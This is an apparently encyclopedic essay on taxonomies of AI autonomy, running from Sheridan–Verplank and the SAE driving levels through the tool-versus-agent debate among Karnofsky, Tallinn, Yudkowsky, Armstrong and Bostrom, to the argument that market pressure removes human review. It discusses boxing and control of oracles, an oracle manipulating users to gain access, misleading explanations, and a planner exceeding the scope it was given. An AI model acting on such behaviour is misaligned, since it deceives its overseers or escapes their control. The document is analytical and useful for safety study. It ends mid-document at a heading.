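# Classifying AI systems by autonomy and power, and whether tools become agents

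## Autonomy, capability and power, and the first scales of automation (1978–2021)

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into levels, based on how much they do without a human, how well they perform their tasks, or how much they could change in the world. The practice is older than modern AI. Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles drew up a ten-step scale in 1978, the car industry got a six-step scale for driving in 2014, and since 2023 researchers and AI companies have published several more for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Readers tend to assume that a higher level means more danger.

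According to a related argument, a program that only gives advice will not stay that way, because people who want more effective help will prefer one that acts, and competing firms will sell it to them. If that is right, a low level is temporary. Judging the argument requires knowing what a level measures, and everyday talk of "more powerful" or "more autonomous" AI conflates several properties.

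### One route planner, several properties

A route planner in a car that can steer itself could run in three modes. In display-only mode, it shows a route and the driver drives. In ask-first mode, it shows a route and drives once the driver approves. In unprompted mode, it reads the driver's calendar, picks a destination and sets off. The software is the same in all three modes, with the same maps, steering program and mistakes. Only its autonomy differs. Autonomy is how far a system operates without human direction, approval or intervention. The software moves between modes through a change in permission, which is what the developer or user allows it to do without asking.

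Capability is what a system can accomplish, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Better traffic data would raise the planner's capability in all three modes without changing its autonomy. A system can also have a lot of autonomy and little capability, like a thermostat that runs for years without supervision but can do only one thing.

A third property is efficacy, or how much a system can change its environment, given its tools and where it operates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, illustrate it with two financial advisers, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. On their account, efficacy depends on how much control the system has over outcomes and how much its surroundings matter to human life. The display-only planner can move the car only through the driver. The ask-first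 and unprompted planners both control the steering, so they have equal efficacy and differ only in autonomy. In a driving simulator, the unprompted planner would be just as capable and autonomous but would have almost no efficacy in the outside world.

Power is the ability to bring about large outcomes, and it comes from a combination of capability, access, resources and scale of deployment. A system can therefore have a great deal of power even if it only makes suggestions. For example, a route planner that only displays directions but runs on fifty million phones can empty a motorway and fill a village street with lorries, a much larger effect than a planner operating unprompted in a single car can have.

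Agency is the capacity to form and carry out goal-directed actions. A route planner exercises more agency if it finds a bridge closed, works out that a ferry would do and books the crossing than if it reads out a stored list of turns. Writers disagree about how much agency makes something an agent. Of the seven definitions from computer science that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, the loosest is from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition on the same list, from Shavit and colleagues, excludes thermostats because it requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. For comparing products, it is usually enough to call a system an agent if it chooses and carries out actions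 toward a goal over several steps, and a tool if it computes and displays answers or options and leaves the action to a human. Some authors also write "agency" where they mean autonomy. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a paper on when machines should refuse instructions, introduces a scale of agency levels but then sets out levels of autonomy.

Three common labels for AI systems describe only capability. Narrow AI performs one task or a limited family of tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. General AI, usually called "artificial general intelligence" or AGI, would handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. None of these labels specifies how autonomous a system is. A narrow chess program can play all night unattended, while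 the owner of a far more general system could in principle restrict it to printing text on a screen.

### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The first widely used scale of automation measured autonomy. It came from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Diving was dangerous and expensive, remote-controlled arms were clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. It was more practical to let a computer do a short stretch of work, such as unscrewing a nut, and then return control to the operator. Designers therefore needed words for the arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control.

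The ten levels are best known in a condensed wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later gave them. In paraphrase:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
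6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it selects to do so.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The display-only planner is at level 4 if it shows one route and at level 2 or 3 if it shows several. The ask-first planner is at level 5. The unprompted planner is at level 7 or higher, depending on what it reports to the driver.

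The default reverses between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 there is a human in the loop, meaning a person whose decision is needed before the system's action takes effect, so if that person falls asleep, nothing happens. At level 6 the action goes ahead unless the person stops it, so someone who falls asleep has in effect consented. This is arguably the most consequential step on the list, although the numbering doesn't distinguish it from the others.

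The list also measures different things at different points. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, and levels 5 to 7 differ in who authorises the action. From 7 to 9 the computer always acts, and the levels differ only in whether the human finds out. A machine at level 9 may therefore report less than one at level 8 without being more autonomous.

### Four functions in place of one ladder

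A single scale also does not show which part of a job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is described by four levels of automation, one for each function.

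A navigation app scores high on acquisition, since it collects traffic data continuously, and high on analysis, since it predicts travel times. It scores low on decision if it offers three routes and waits for the driver to choose, and zero on implementation, because the driver steers. Simple cruise control is close to the reverse, since the driver looks at the road, judges the conditions and chooses a speed, and the machine holds it. It is therefore unclear which of the two is more automated overall.

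Each system can be described by four scores, (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄), in the order of the functions. System A is clearly more automated than system B if A scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The navigation app scores higher on the early functions and cruise control on the last, so neither is clearly more automated. Ranking them requires deciding how much steering counts against analysing, and people will decide that differently depending on what they think matters.

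The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues judged automation first by its effect on the people who work with the machine, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put the effect on people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, a driver whose car steers itself has to monitor the steering instead, and it isn't obvious that people are better at monitoring than at steering.

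### Six levels of driving

When people speak of levels of autonomy, most now have in mind the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which is organised around who has to watch and who has to step in. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued the document in 2014. The levels describe how a human and a machine divide up the driving, meaning steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to what is on the road. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists among the criteria the "fallback", meaning who takes over when something goes wrong, and the conditions under which the system can operate, such as certain roads or certain weather.

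| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who must be ready to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | No sustained part of the driving | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, one of the two | The driver, at any moment |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed together | The driver, who must keep watching the road and step in without waiting for an alert |
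| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | All of the driving, under set conditions | A user who need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it |
| 4: High Driving Automation | All of the driving, under set conditions, including the fallback | Nobody, while those conditions hold or the system is bringing the car to a safe stop |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | All of the driving, without such limits on conditions, including the fallback | Nobody |

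The boundary between levels 3 and 4 has caused the most confusion. SAE International illustrates level 3 with a failure during a trip. The person in the car is supposed to take over, and if they don't, the car may do something crude, such as stop in its lane. It illustrates level 4 with a catastrophic event, such as a complete loss of power, in which the system itself brings the car to a state of minimal risk. According to the trade magazine Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, SAE tried to clarify the boundary in its 2021 revision, while acknowledging that some level 3 systems may perform part of the fallback and some level 4 systems may still alert the people inside. In the same revision, SAE named levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" to distinguish them from the "automated driving systems" of levels 3 to 5.

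Several of the standard's rules limit what people can infer from a level. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in the next street. It also describes the role that the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver, and the feature is still at level 1.

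Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over part of the driving on a sustained basis. But it brakes without the driver's approval, which would put it at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. The two scales treat the device differently because Sheridan and Verplank's is based on who authorises an action, while the other is based on who is driving.

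SAE International presents its driving levels as descriptive rather than normative, so a higher level does not mean a better or safer system. It also advises against using several terms, including "autonomous", but that advice has had little effect. Mirsky has since adapted the levels into a scale of autonomy for AI systems in general, and so have Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

### What the numbers mean

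All of these scales are ordinal, so their numbers give only an order. Level 4 is above level 2 but is not twice level 2, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. In driving, these two steps differ in kind, because going from 1 to 2 automates a second control, while going from 2 to 3 relieves the human of watching the road.

Relabelling the levels with any other rising numbers tests whether a claim uses only their order, because such a claim will still hold. For example, if one fleet has a level 2 car and a level 4 car, and another has two level 3 cars, both fleets average 3. If levels 0 to 5 are relabelled 0, 1, 2, 10, 50 and 51, the mixed fleet averages 26 and the uniform one 10. With the equally legitimate labels 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the mixed fleet averages 6.5 and the uniform one still averages 10. An average level, or a statement that autonomy rose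 by 40 per cent, therefore depends on the choice of labels. The statements "half the cars in the mixed fleet are at level 3 or above" and "this product moved from level 2 to level 3" hold under any labelling.

The same number also means different things on different scales. At level 4 on the undersea scale, a computer makes a suggestion, while at level 4 on the driving scale, a car drives itself with nobody ready to take the wheel.

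### Four routes by which autonomy can rise

Drift toward autonomy means that AI systems do more over time without human involvement. This can happen in four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An existing product can gain permissions, as grammar checkers have. They used to underline a mistake and wait, but Mirsky observes that they now often correct it without explicit permission. Mirsky still places them at the level of "support" because the writer can reject the change, although the paper's own example of that level is a checker that changes nothing until the user approves. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the checker has moved from suggesting corrections to making them without waiting for approval.

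Agent products can also replace tools without any single product changing. For example, a commuter might delete a map app and start taking driverless taxis. The app can do no more than before, but more of the city's driving now happens without a human driver. A history of the app's features would not show this shift.

Users can also make a system more autonomous by delegating more to it, even if the developer changes nothing. The owner of the ask-first planner reads every route carefully in the first week, approves routes without reading them in the second month, and eventually switches on a standing approval that was in the menu from the start. SAE's levels would miss most of this change because they are designed to record the role the human is supposed to play, and a person who approves everything unread isn't really supervising the system. Detecting the change requires records of what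 users do.

Finally, a system can exceed the scope it was given. The driver has told the planner to avoid toll roads, but it takes one anyway because it is faster. The planner's autonomy in practice has increased, although nobody granted it more. This matters for the argument that demand turns tools into agents, because customers who want more effective help might bring about new permissions, replacement by agent products and growing delegation, but they did not ask for the toll road. A count of such incidents measures how well developers control their systems rather than what buyers want.

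## Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools (2011–2014)

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) asked why a machine far more intelligent than people would have to act at all, given that Google Maps is useful and only shows routes. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

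The institute's researchers expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a score, and to reshape the world to raise that score. They wanted to find in advance a function whose highest-scoring worlds would suit people. Karnofsky thought launching such a system would be reckless, however carefully they prepared. He put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it. He proposed instead to leave out the part of the program that acts.

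### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that start with the same step, calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The agent then executes *A*, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, showing what *A* is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably have and which other actions would also produce a high *P*.

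In Google Maps, *A* is a route, *P* combines factors such as distance and likely traffic, and *D* is the program's data about the roads. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. The program gains nothing if the user accepts its first suggestion, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. The program could still misinterpret the request and rank a bad route first.

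The proposal depends on being able to separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can do that, they can replace "execute" with "display", and he thought they could do it in most or all modern software. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's question-answering program, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He was less sure about general AI. His intuition was that intelligence involves considering and scoring several actions before carrying any out, but he said he was not highly confident of this.

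Some people objected that a tool would need to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would take its data as given and, if more would help, display a suggestion to collect it. Even the original proposal for tool AI allowed permissions to rise gradually, since people could later let the tool skip some of the human review once experience had shown that this worked as intended.

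### Adding the loop back

A year before the essay, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the idea in an email exchange, where Karnofsky wrote out a version of it as a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the best action.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was sympathetic to the institute, pointed out that such a tool could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could write a "master" program that repeatedly sends the tool a question and carries out the answer. In his example, the question is which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

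Karnofsky conceded that the extension would probably be easy. He was less certain how much it could achieve, because a program that can only send data may not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. This doubt concerns the system's efficacy rather than its capability. He also thought that people would have little reason to try. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though driverless taxis suggest that people do find it tempting.

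The ease of separating the two steps therefore supports both sides of the argument. If one programmer can remove the execution step, another can put it back, so a short piece of code is always enough to turn a tool of this kind into an agent.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that his tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and a greedy user could ask it for superweapons. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances. He meant his proposal to deal with machines that pursue harmful goals, and he expected other measures to deal with harmful users.

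### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later in 2012. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on superintelligence, summarised his position in *Superintelligence 16* (2014). He argued that formally specifying a tool AI that would not be catastrophic is hard, and that researchers who study agents would be useful in building one. He also rejected the charge of neglecting tool AI, because many other proposals seemed just as obvious to the people who made them. Only his argument about specification bears on whether displaying an action can safely replace executing it, and it applies to both halves of Karnofsky's program.

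Yudkowsky first denied that the calculation could be a simple loop through all possible actions. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and for harder problems, finding good options takes original research. He gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could outdo human researchers on such problems would have to invent methods and write programs of its own before it displayed anything, so a person who reads only the final answer would not be supervising most of the work.

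His second objection concerned the display. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full answer is a search tree with billions of move sequences. A summary a person can read has to omit nearly all of it, so the program needs a criterion for choosing what to include.

It is not obvious what that criterion should be. One candidate is the accuracy of the user's beliefs about what will happen. But a commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and reads that death is unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. Another candidate is how good the result is, but a program using this criterion might display something false because believing it would lead to a good result.

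Grace's partial answer was to have the tool search for plans without considering how people will react to them. Suppose one plan would cure 1,000 patients but has a side effect so bad that a reader has only a 1 per cent chance of approving it. Another would cure 600, and its description hides the same side effect so well that the chance of approval is 90 per cent. A search that scores each plan as if someone will carry it out picks the first, because it would cure more patients. The reader sees the side effect and refuses. A search that scores each description by its expected effect picks the second, because 90 per cent of 600 is 540 and 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10.

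Scoring plans rather than persuasive words removes the incentive to hide the side effect. But as Grace noted, a user can still overlook a harm that nobody tried to hide.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software already runs as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone, because the benefit of a person's advice often doesn't justify the effort of getting it. People notice the programs that display suggestions because those are the ones they deal with directly.

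These objections don't rule out replacing "execute" with "display", but they undermine the inference that a system without an execution step is safe, because harm can come from the search or from the explanation. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky still disagreed about whether people could see enough of the reasoning to catch a bad suggestion. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms in which it would be hard to trace why any one film was recommended. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to do this.

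Neural networks sharpen the disagreement because their developers train them on data instead of writing the calculation line by line. The developers can block the output from triggering an action even if they can't identify the part of the program that scores the options. One member of Grace's reading group thought that opaque systems like these could produce an agent internally, but that a transparent problem-solver, which its user can pause and inspect, could not.

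### The oracle as a confined agent

The oracle was the best-developed version of a system that doesn't act. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals. Nobody had solved that problem in general, so they asked whether restricting the system to answers would make it manageable. They reviewed various methods of control and found considerable difficulties even with a system this limited.

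Some of the difficulties with an oracle lie with its users, and Armstrong (2013) named traps, social engineering and simple dependence. In social engineering, an oracle might use its answers to manipulate people into giving away access or information. Dependence can develop when an oracle is right for years. Its users may stop checking its answers and lose the ability to do so, much as the owner of a route planner comes to approve routes without reading them. Armstrong nevertheless considered oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and thought that developers could add many more layers of precaution.

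Karnofsky complained that the 2012 paper assumed an oracle to be an agent trapped in a box, with drives of its own that people had to contain, whereas the tool he proposed was supposed to have no drives.

*Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) quotes an older argument by Yudkowsky that even a question-answering machine would need goals. A person who is asked the time and says "7:30" does not seem to be pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on having bought a watch and learned to turn their head. Likewise, a system that works out answers to hard questions has to choose what to learn and how to think about it. This shows that answering takes a lot of directed work. It is less clear that the work requires a lasting goal that could conflict with what people want, and a calculator gives correct answers without one.

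### Bostrom's four types

In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), Nick Bostrom compared the risks of oracles and tools with those of two other types, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out one high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on open-ended objectives without waiting for commands. Bostrom defined a tool by its internal workings, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behavior". An oracle is a question-answering system, however it works internally, so it may be a tool or an agent that can act only by answering.

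His comparison uses two families of safeguards. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it so that it can affect the world only through narrow channels (boxing). Motivation selection shapes what the system aims at, for example by giving it modest aims so that it has little reason to affect anything beyond its task (domesticity). The anonymous notes *From Superinelligence* summarise how well each safeguard fits each type.

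| Type | Safeguards that fit | How it can fail | Advantage for whoever runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Boxing and domesticity fit fully; people can verify some answers or compare several oracles | Its answers mislead people, or its operator uses good answers badly | Great power, possibly enough to dominate the world |
| Genie | Boxing and domesticity fit in part; people can ask for a preview and review the work in stages | It misunderstands a command, or its operator gives a foolish one | Great power, possibly enough to dominate the world |
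| Sovereign | Boxing does not fit; its safety depends almost entirely on its motivation | Its objectives contain a mistake, and there may be no second try | The same potential power for its sponsor, but no operator can hijack it once it is running |
| Tool | Boxing may fit, depending on how it works | Its search finds a harmful solution or begins to behave like an agent | On Karnofsky's account, whatever the user wants |

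A system counts as a sovereign because of its autonomy. The definition sets no minimum of power or intelligence, although the word suggests a ruler. Grace observed that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, and so would a human being, if artificial.

Grace also suggested sorting the types by agency, meaning how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and autonomy, meaning how little say people still have in what it does. As an example of a system with a lot of autonomy and very little agency, she imagined a program that reads scientific papers and keeps writing popular books about them, with nobody directing it and without pursuing any particular result. None of Bostrom's four types describes it well.

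### Curing a disease

Suppose a health ministry wants to cure an infectious disease, and has all four types available.

The ministry asks the oracle which compound would work, and it replies with a formula and instructions. Chemists make the compound, doctors test it and officials decide whether to distribute it, so people can stop the process at several points. An oracle that nobody trusts could still be useful if its answer is hard to find but easy to verify, as many mathematical proofs are. A drug is much harder to verify, because trials take years and some side effects appear only later. The ministry could put the same question to several oracles, although their agreement would mean little if they shared a flaw. The oracle could also be misused, because it would answer a minister who asked how to make the disease spread faster.

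The ministry tells the genie to "cure this disease". The genie designs the drug, orders the materials, manufactures and distributes it, then waits for the next command. The ministry no longer has to do the work, but it also can't check each step before the next begins unless it demands a preview and approves each stage separately. Otherwise the genie might put the drug in the water supply, which would treat everyone, including people who had refused it and people it would harm.

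The problem is to specify both the task and everything the genie should not do while carrying it out. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives a simpler example, in which a system told to paint one car pink should stop after that car instead of trying to paint as many as it can.

The sovereign might not need a request. With a standing objective to improve public health, it could decide for itself that this disease deserved attention, fund the laboratories, run the campaign and move on to the next problem, without the ministry having to know which disease mattered most. But if the objective counted infections and ignored freedom of movement, the sovereign might confine people to their homes indefinitely, and it would not stop for a new command, when someone could object. A sovereign could have a preview function and require its sponsor's approval,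 but that would reduce its autonomy.

A researcher would give the tool a formal criterion, such as "destroys the pathogen in a dish", and it would return a ranked list of compounds. Bleach meets this criterion, and any researcher would know to reject it, but they might miss a compound that clears the infection and damages fertility twenty years later. The search could also do harm while it was still running. In 2011, Tallinn asked what would prevent a powerful system from consuming vast resources to calculate or test an answer. Bostrom suggested that a strong search might contain other searches, which might find dangerous ways of carrying out the main one.

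The ministry sees only a recommendation on a screen, so it can't tell whether an oracle or a tool produced it. But an oracle that is a confined agent may choose an answer for its effect on the reader, while a tool of the kind Karnofsky had in mind would not.

### Why Bostrom does not rank them

The obvious ranking puts oracles as the safest, then genies, then sovereigns, which is also the order of increasing autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an oracle that recommends one option is at level 4, a genie that waits for approval of its preview is at level 5, and a sovereign that acts unprompted is at level 7 or above. Bostrom agreed that oracles are attractive because both capability control and motivation selection apply to them, while usually only motivation selection applies to sovereigns. But he thought that further research was needed to determine which type was safest, and that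 the answer might depend on the conditions of deployment.

Each type can more or less imitate the others. An operator who repeatedly asks an oracle what to do and follows its answers exactly has something close to a genie that acts through a human. A genie that receives the command "answer my questions and do nothing else" behaves like an oracle, and a sovereign could have the objective of obeying one person, which would make it much like a genie. The types therefore have much the same ultimate capability but differ in how people try to control them. A safety ranking has to assume that people will keep using each type as its designers intended.

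The difference between a genie and a sovereign is especially small because it depends on the scope of the command. A genie told to "cure this disease" waits for another command when it finishes. If it accepts a command with no end, such as "keep the country free of disease", it becomes a sovereign in practice, even if nobody has changed its software. Bostrom considered the genie a compromise with many of the disadvantages of both oracles and sovereigns. If its owners confine it closely enough to be safe, they may as well ask it for blueprints, which would make it an oracle.

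An oracle could give a great deal of power to one person, its operator, who might be corrupt or unwise, even if all its answers were truthful. A sovereign might protect against this, because nobody can redirect it once it is running. It could even carry out a plan that people would have chosen without knowing their own place in the resulting society. But this protection begins only after launch. Whoever sets the sovereign's objectives still decides what it does, and a corrupt sponsor would be worse than a corrupt operator with an oracle, because nobody could correct the result.

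Bostrom was also unconvinced that tools are safe. To replace a superintelligent agent across many tasks, a tool would need powerful internal search and planning, which could produce unintended agent-like behaviour. In that case, he thought it better to build an agent deliberately, so that its programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its output. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a possibility. Deliberate design makes the criteria easier to see only if programmers know how to put them into the system, and Karnofsky's main objection to the institute was that programmers would probably get the criteria wrong.

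In the reading group, Grace questioned the assumption that a powerful tool must search for the best action. A tool might describe the main consequences of a plan that its user already has. It would select its output for accuracy rather than for its effect on the world, and it might not search through options at all. Much of Bostrom's argument would not apply to such a tool, but it would do less than Karnofsky's tool because the user would have to come up with the plan.

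### What each ordering assumes

The intuitive order assumes that the main danger is the system itself, and that the people who act on its output are honest and competent. If so, every human decision is another chance to stop a mistake, and an oracle leaves the most decisions to people. Armstrong's claim that oracles are strictly safer makes sense as a comparison between a system that can only answer questions and one without that limit, both run by the same people. Bostrom is reluctant to rank the types because he treats those people as a source of danger too, and supposes that the system is powerful enough for a single operator to do enormous damage with it.

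Invented numbers show how the risk of misuse can make an oracle more dangerous than a sovereign. Suppose an oracle has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through its own faults, and its operator has an independent 20 per cent chance of misusing it disastrously. Suppose the corresponding chances for a sovereign and its sponsor are 15 per cent and 2 per cent. The probability of at least one disaster is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24 per cent, for the oracle and 1 − (0.85 × 0.98), or about 17 per cent, for the sovereign. If the oracle's operator has only a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the oracle's total falls to about 6 per cent and it is the safer system, as intuition suggests. Nobody knows the real values for systems of this kind, so anyone who ranks the types has to guess them.

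A participant in Grace's reading group classed calculators and search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. The same participant noted that failures of trading systems had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while bankers who relied on ill-suited risk models may have cost hundreds of billions in the global financial crisis. The comparison is rough because it ignores how much money depended on each kind of software, and another participant thought it would be fairer to compare electronic trading with the shouting traders it replaced. Even so, the larger loss came from people acting on estimates that tools produced, a danger the intuitive order leaves out.

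## The argument that demand turns tools into agents (2011–2018)

When Karnofsky said in 2011 that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to a car, he was making a prediction about customers. Over the next seven years, several writers predicted the opposite. They expected the people who use limited AI systems, and the firms that sell them, to remove the limits because the limits are expensive. In steps, the argument runs:

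1. People use AI to get outcomes, and they value advice only as a means to an outcome.
2. Having a person check the advice and act on it costs time and money.
3. Whoever removes that person gains an advantage over rivals who don't.
4. Therefore, systems that only advise lose ground to systems that act.

Lines 1 to 3 are premises and line 4 is the conclusion. Tools can lose ground without disappearing. For example, a fall in their share of the work from 90 to 40 per cent over a decade would fit the conclusion. They could lose ground through new permissions, a switch to agent products or growing delegation.

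The demand argument also applies to AI that makes somewhat worse decisions than people, because people may still choose a system that is much faster or cheaper. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, from the research project AI Impacts, sets out a related argument that does require AI to make better decisions. In that argument, AI systems become much more competent at making decisions, so people allocate most decisions to them.

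The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In the economic half of the essay, Gwern argues that buyers want the result itself rather than advice on how to get it. In Gwern's examples, nobody wants excellent advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds if they could have the profit, or good directions from Google Maps if they could arrive without driving. Gwern writes, "Autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", and treats everything else as a substitute. In the other half, Gwern argues separately that acting makes a system more intelligent.

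### How review comes to take most of the time

Gwern supports premise 2 with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process speeds up when one step gets faster. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Even if the step takes no time, the process can't become more than 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast. For a step that takes 10 per cent of the time, the process can speed up by at most about 11 per cent (Gwern gives 10, which is slightly too low).

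Suppose a program takes 50 seconds to prepare a decision on an insurance claim, and a person then takes 50 seconds to review it. Dropping the review would double the speed. If engineers make the program ten times as fast, each claim takes 55 seconds, 50 of which are spent on review. The whole process is then only 1.8 times as fast as before, but dropping the review would now make it 11 times as fast, cutting the time per claim from 55 seconds to 5.

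The reviewer takes as long as before, but the firm now loses much more by waiting. This suggests that the pressure to remove people will grow as AI improves, even if nobody's preferences change.

The 11-fold figure assumes that the program waits while a person reviews each claim. An insurer could instead hire ten reviewers and let the program start on the next claim. Ten people who each take 50 seconds finish one claim every 5 seconds on average, so the insurer processes as many claims as it would without review but has to pay the reviewers' wages. Each claim still takes at least 55 seconds, but a claimant who has already waited a week won't notice the extra 50. Removing review brings the full gain in speed only where a short delay matters or reviewers are scarce. Elsewhere, premise 2 is mostly about the wages saved by removing review.

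### Trading, and what an error costs

Short delays are very costly in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, better software can never make those decisions more than twice as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use the same example in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling general AI. They expect financial firms to adopt most advances toward general AI quickly, with little opportunity for a person to vet every decision, and conclude that oracles are unlikely to remain pure oracles for long.

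Trading programs show that firms will remove people to save time. They are weaker evidence that firms want agents, because a program can trade with a lot of autonomy and very little agency. One reader of Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on a related argument, thought that a high-frequency trading system was no more like an agent than a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door.

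In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million because of a software glitch. Gwern did not find this too surprising, because a profitable firm in that business can't keep many people in the loop, and those few may not find a fault before the losses mount. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) treats the loss as a sign that some companies will accept the danger of a malfunction if the potential profit is large enough. But the loss also illustrates an objection to premise 3, which is that a firm that has to pay for its program's errors may do better than its rivals by keeping its reviewers.

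The insurance example can test this objection. Suppose the firm earns $1 per claim, and each error costs it *L* dollars. Errors occur in 0.5 per cent of claims with review and 1.5 per cent without. The firm has one program and one reviewer, who work in turn, and there are always more claims waiting. Ignoring wages, the firm earns (1 − 0.005*L*) / 55 dollars per second with review and (1 − 0.015*L*) / 5 without. Dropping review pays if

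11 × (1 − 0.015*L*) > 1 − 0.005*L*,

which simplifies to 10 > 0.16*L*, or *L* < $62.50.

If an error costs $50, the firm does better without review, even though it makes three times as many errors per claim and 33 times as many per hour. At $100 per error, it does better with review.

With the original program, which took 50 seconds, the threshold would have been $40. The faster program has therefore made it worthwhile to tolerate costlier errors, as Gwern's argument suggests. But speed can't raise the threshold above about $67, because at that point the average cost of errors on an unreviewed claim (1.5 per cent of $67) equals the $1 the claim earns. If errors cost more than that, unreviewed claims lose money on average however fast the program runs, and dropping review would be worthwhile only if the program made fewer errors.

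The result also depends on who pays for errors. If the firm bears only half of each loss, it will drop review whenever the total loss per error is below $125. Suppose an error does $100 of damage, half of which falls on customers. Dropping review raises the firm's income from about $49 an hour to $180, but if customers' losses are included, it turns a net gain of about $33 an hour into a net loss of $360. The firm would keep review if it had to pay for all the damage, so the strength of the liability objection depends on how much of the loss the law makes firms bear.

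Sotala expects the danger of malfunctions to restrain established companies more than startups, which have an incentive to outcompete them by using autonomous AI. A company with few assets can't pay for a large error, so it is in much the same position as the firm that bears half the loss. Sotala's later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), examines how AI systems might come to act autonomously. It describes an extreme use of limited liability, in which someone puts several AI systems in charge of their own companies, gives each a little money and risks nothing more. If some of these companies succeed, established competitors come under pressure to hand control to AI too.

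### Chess players, pilots and drones

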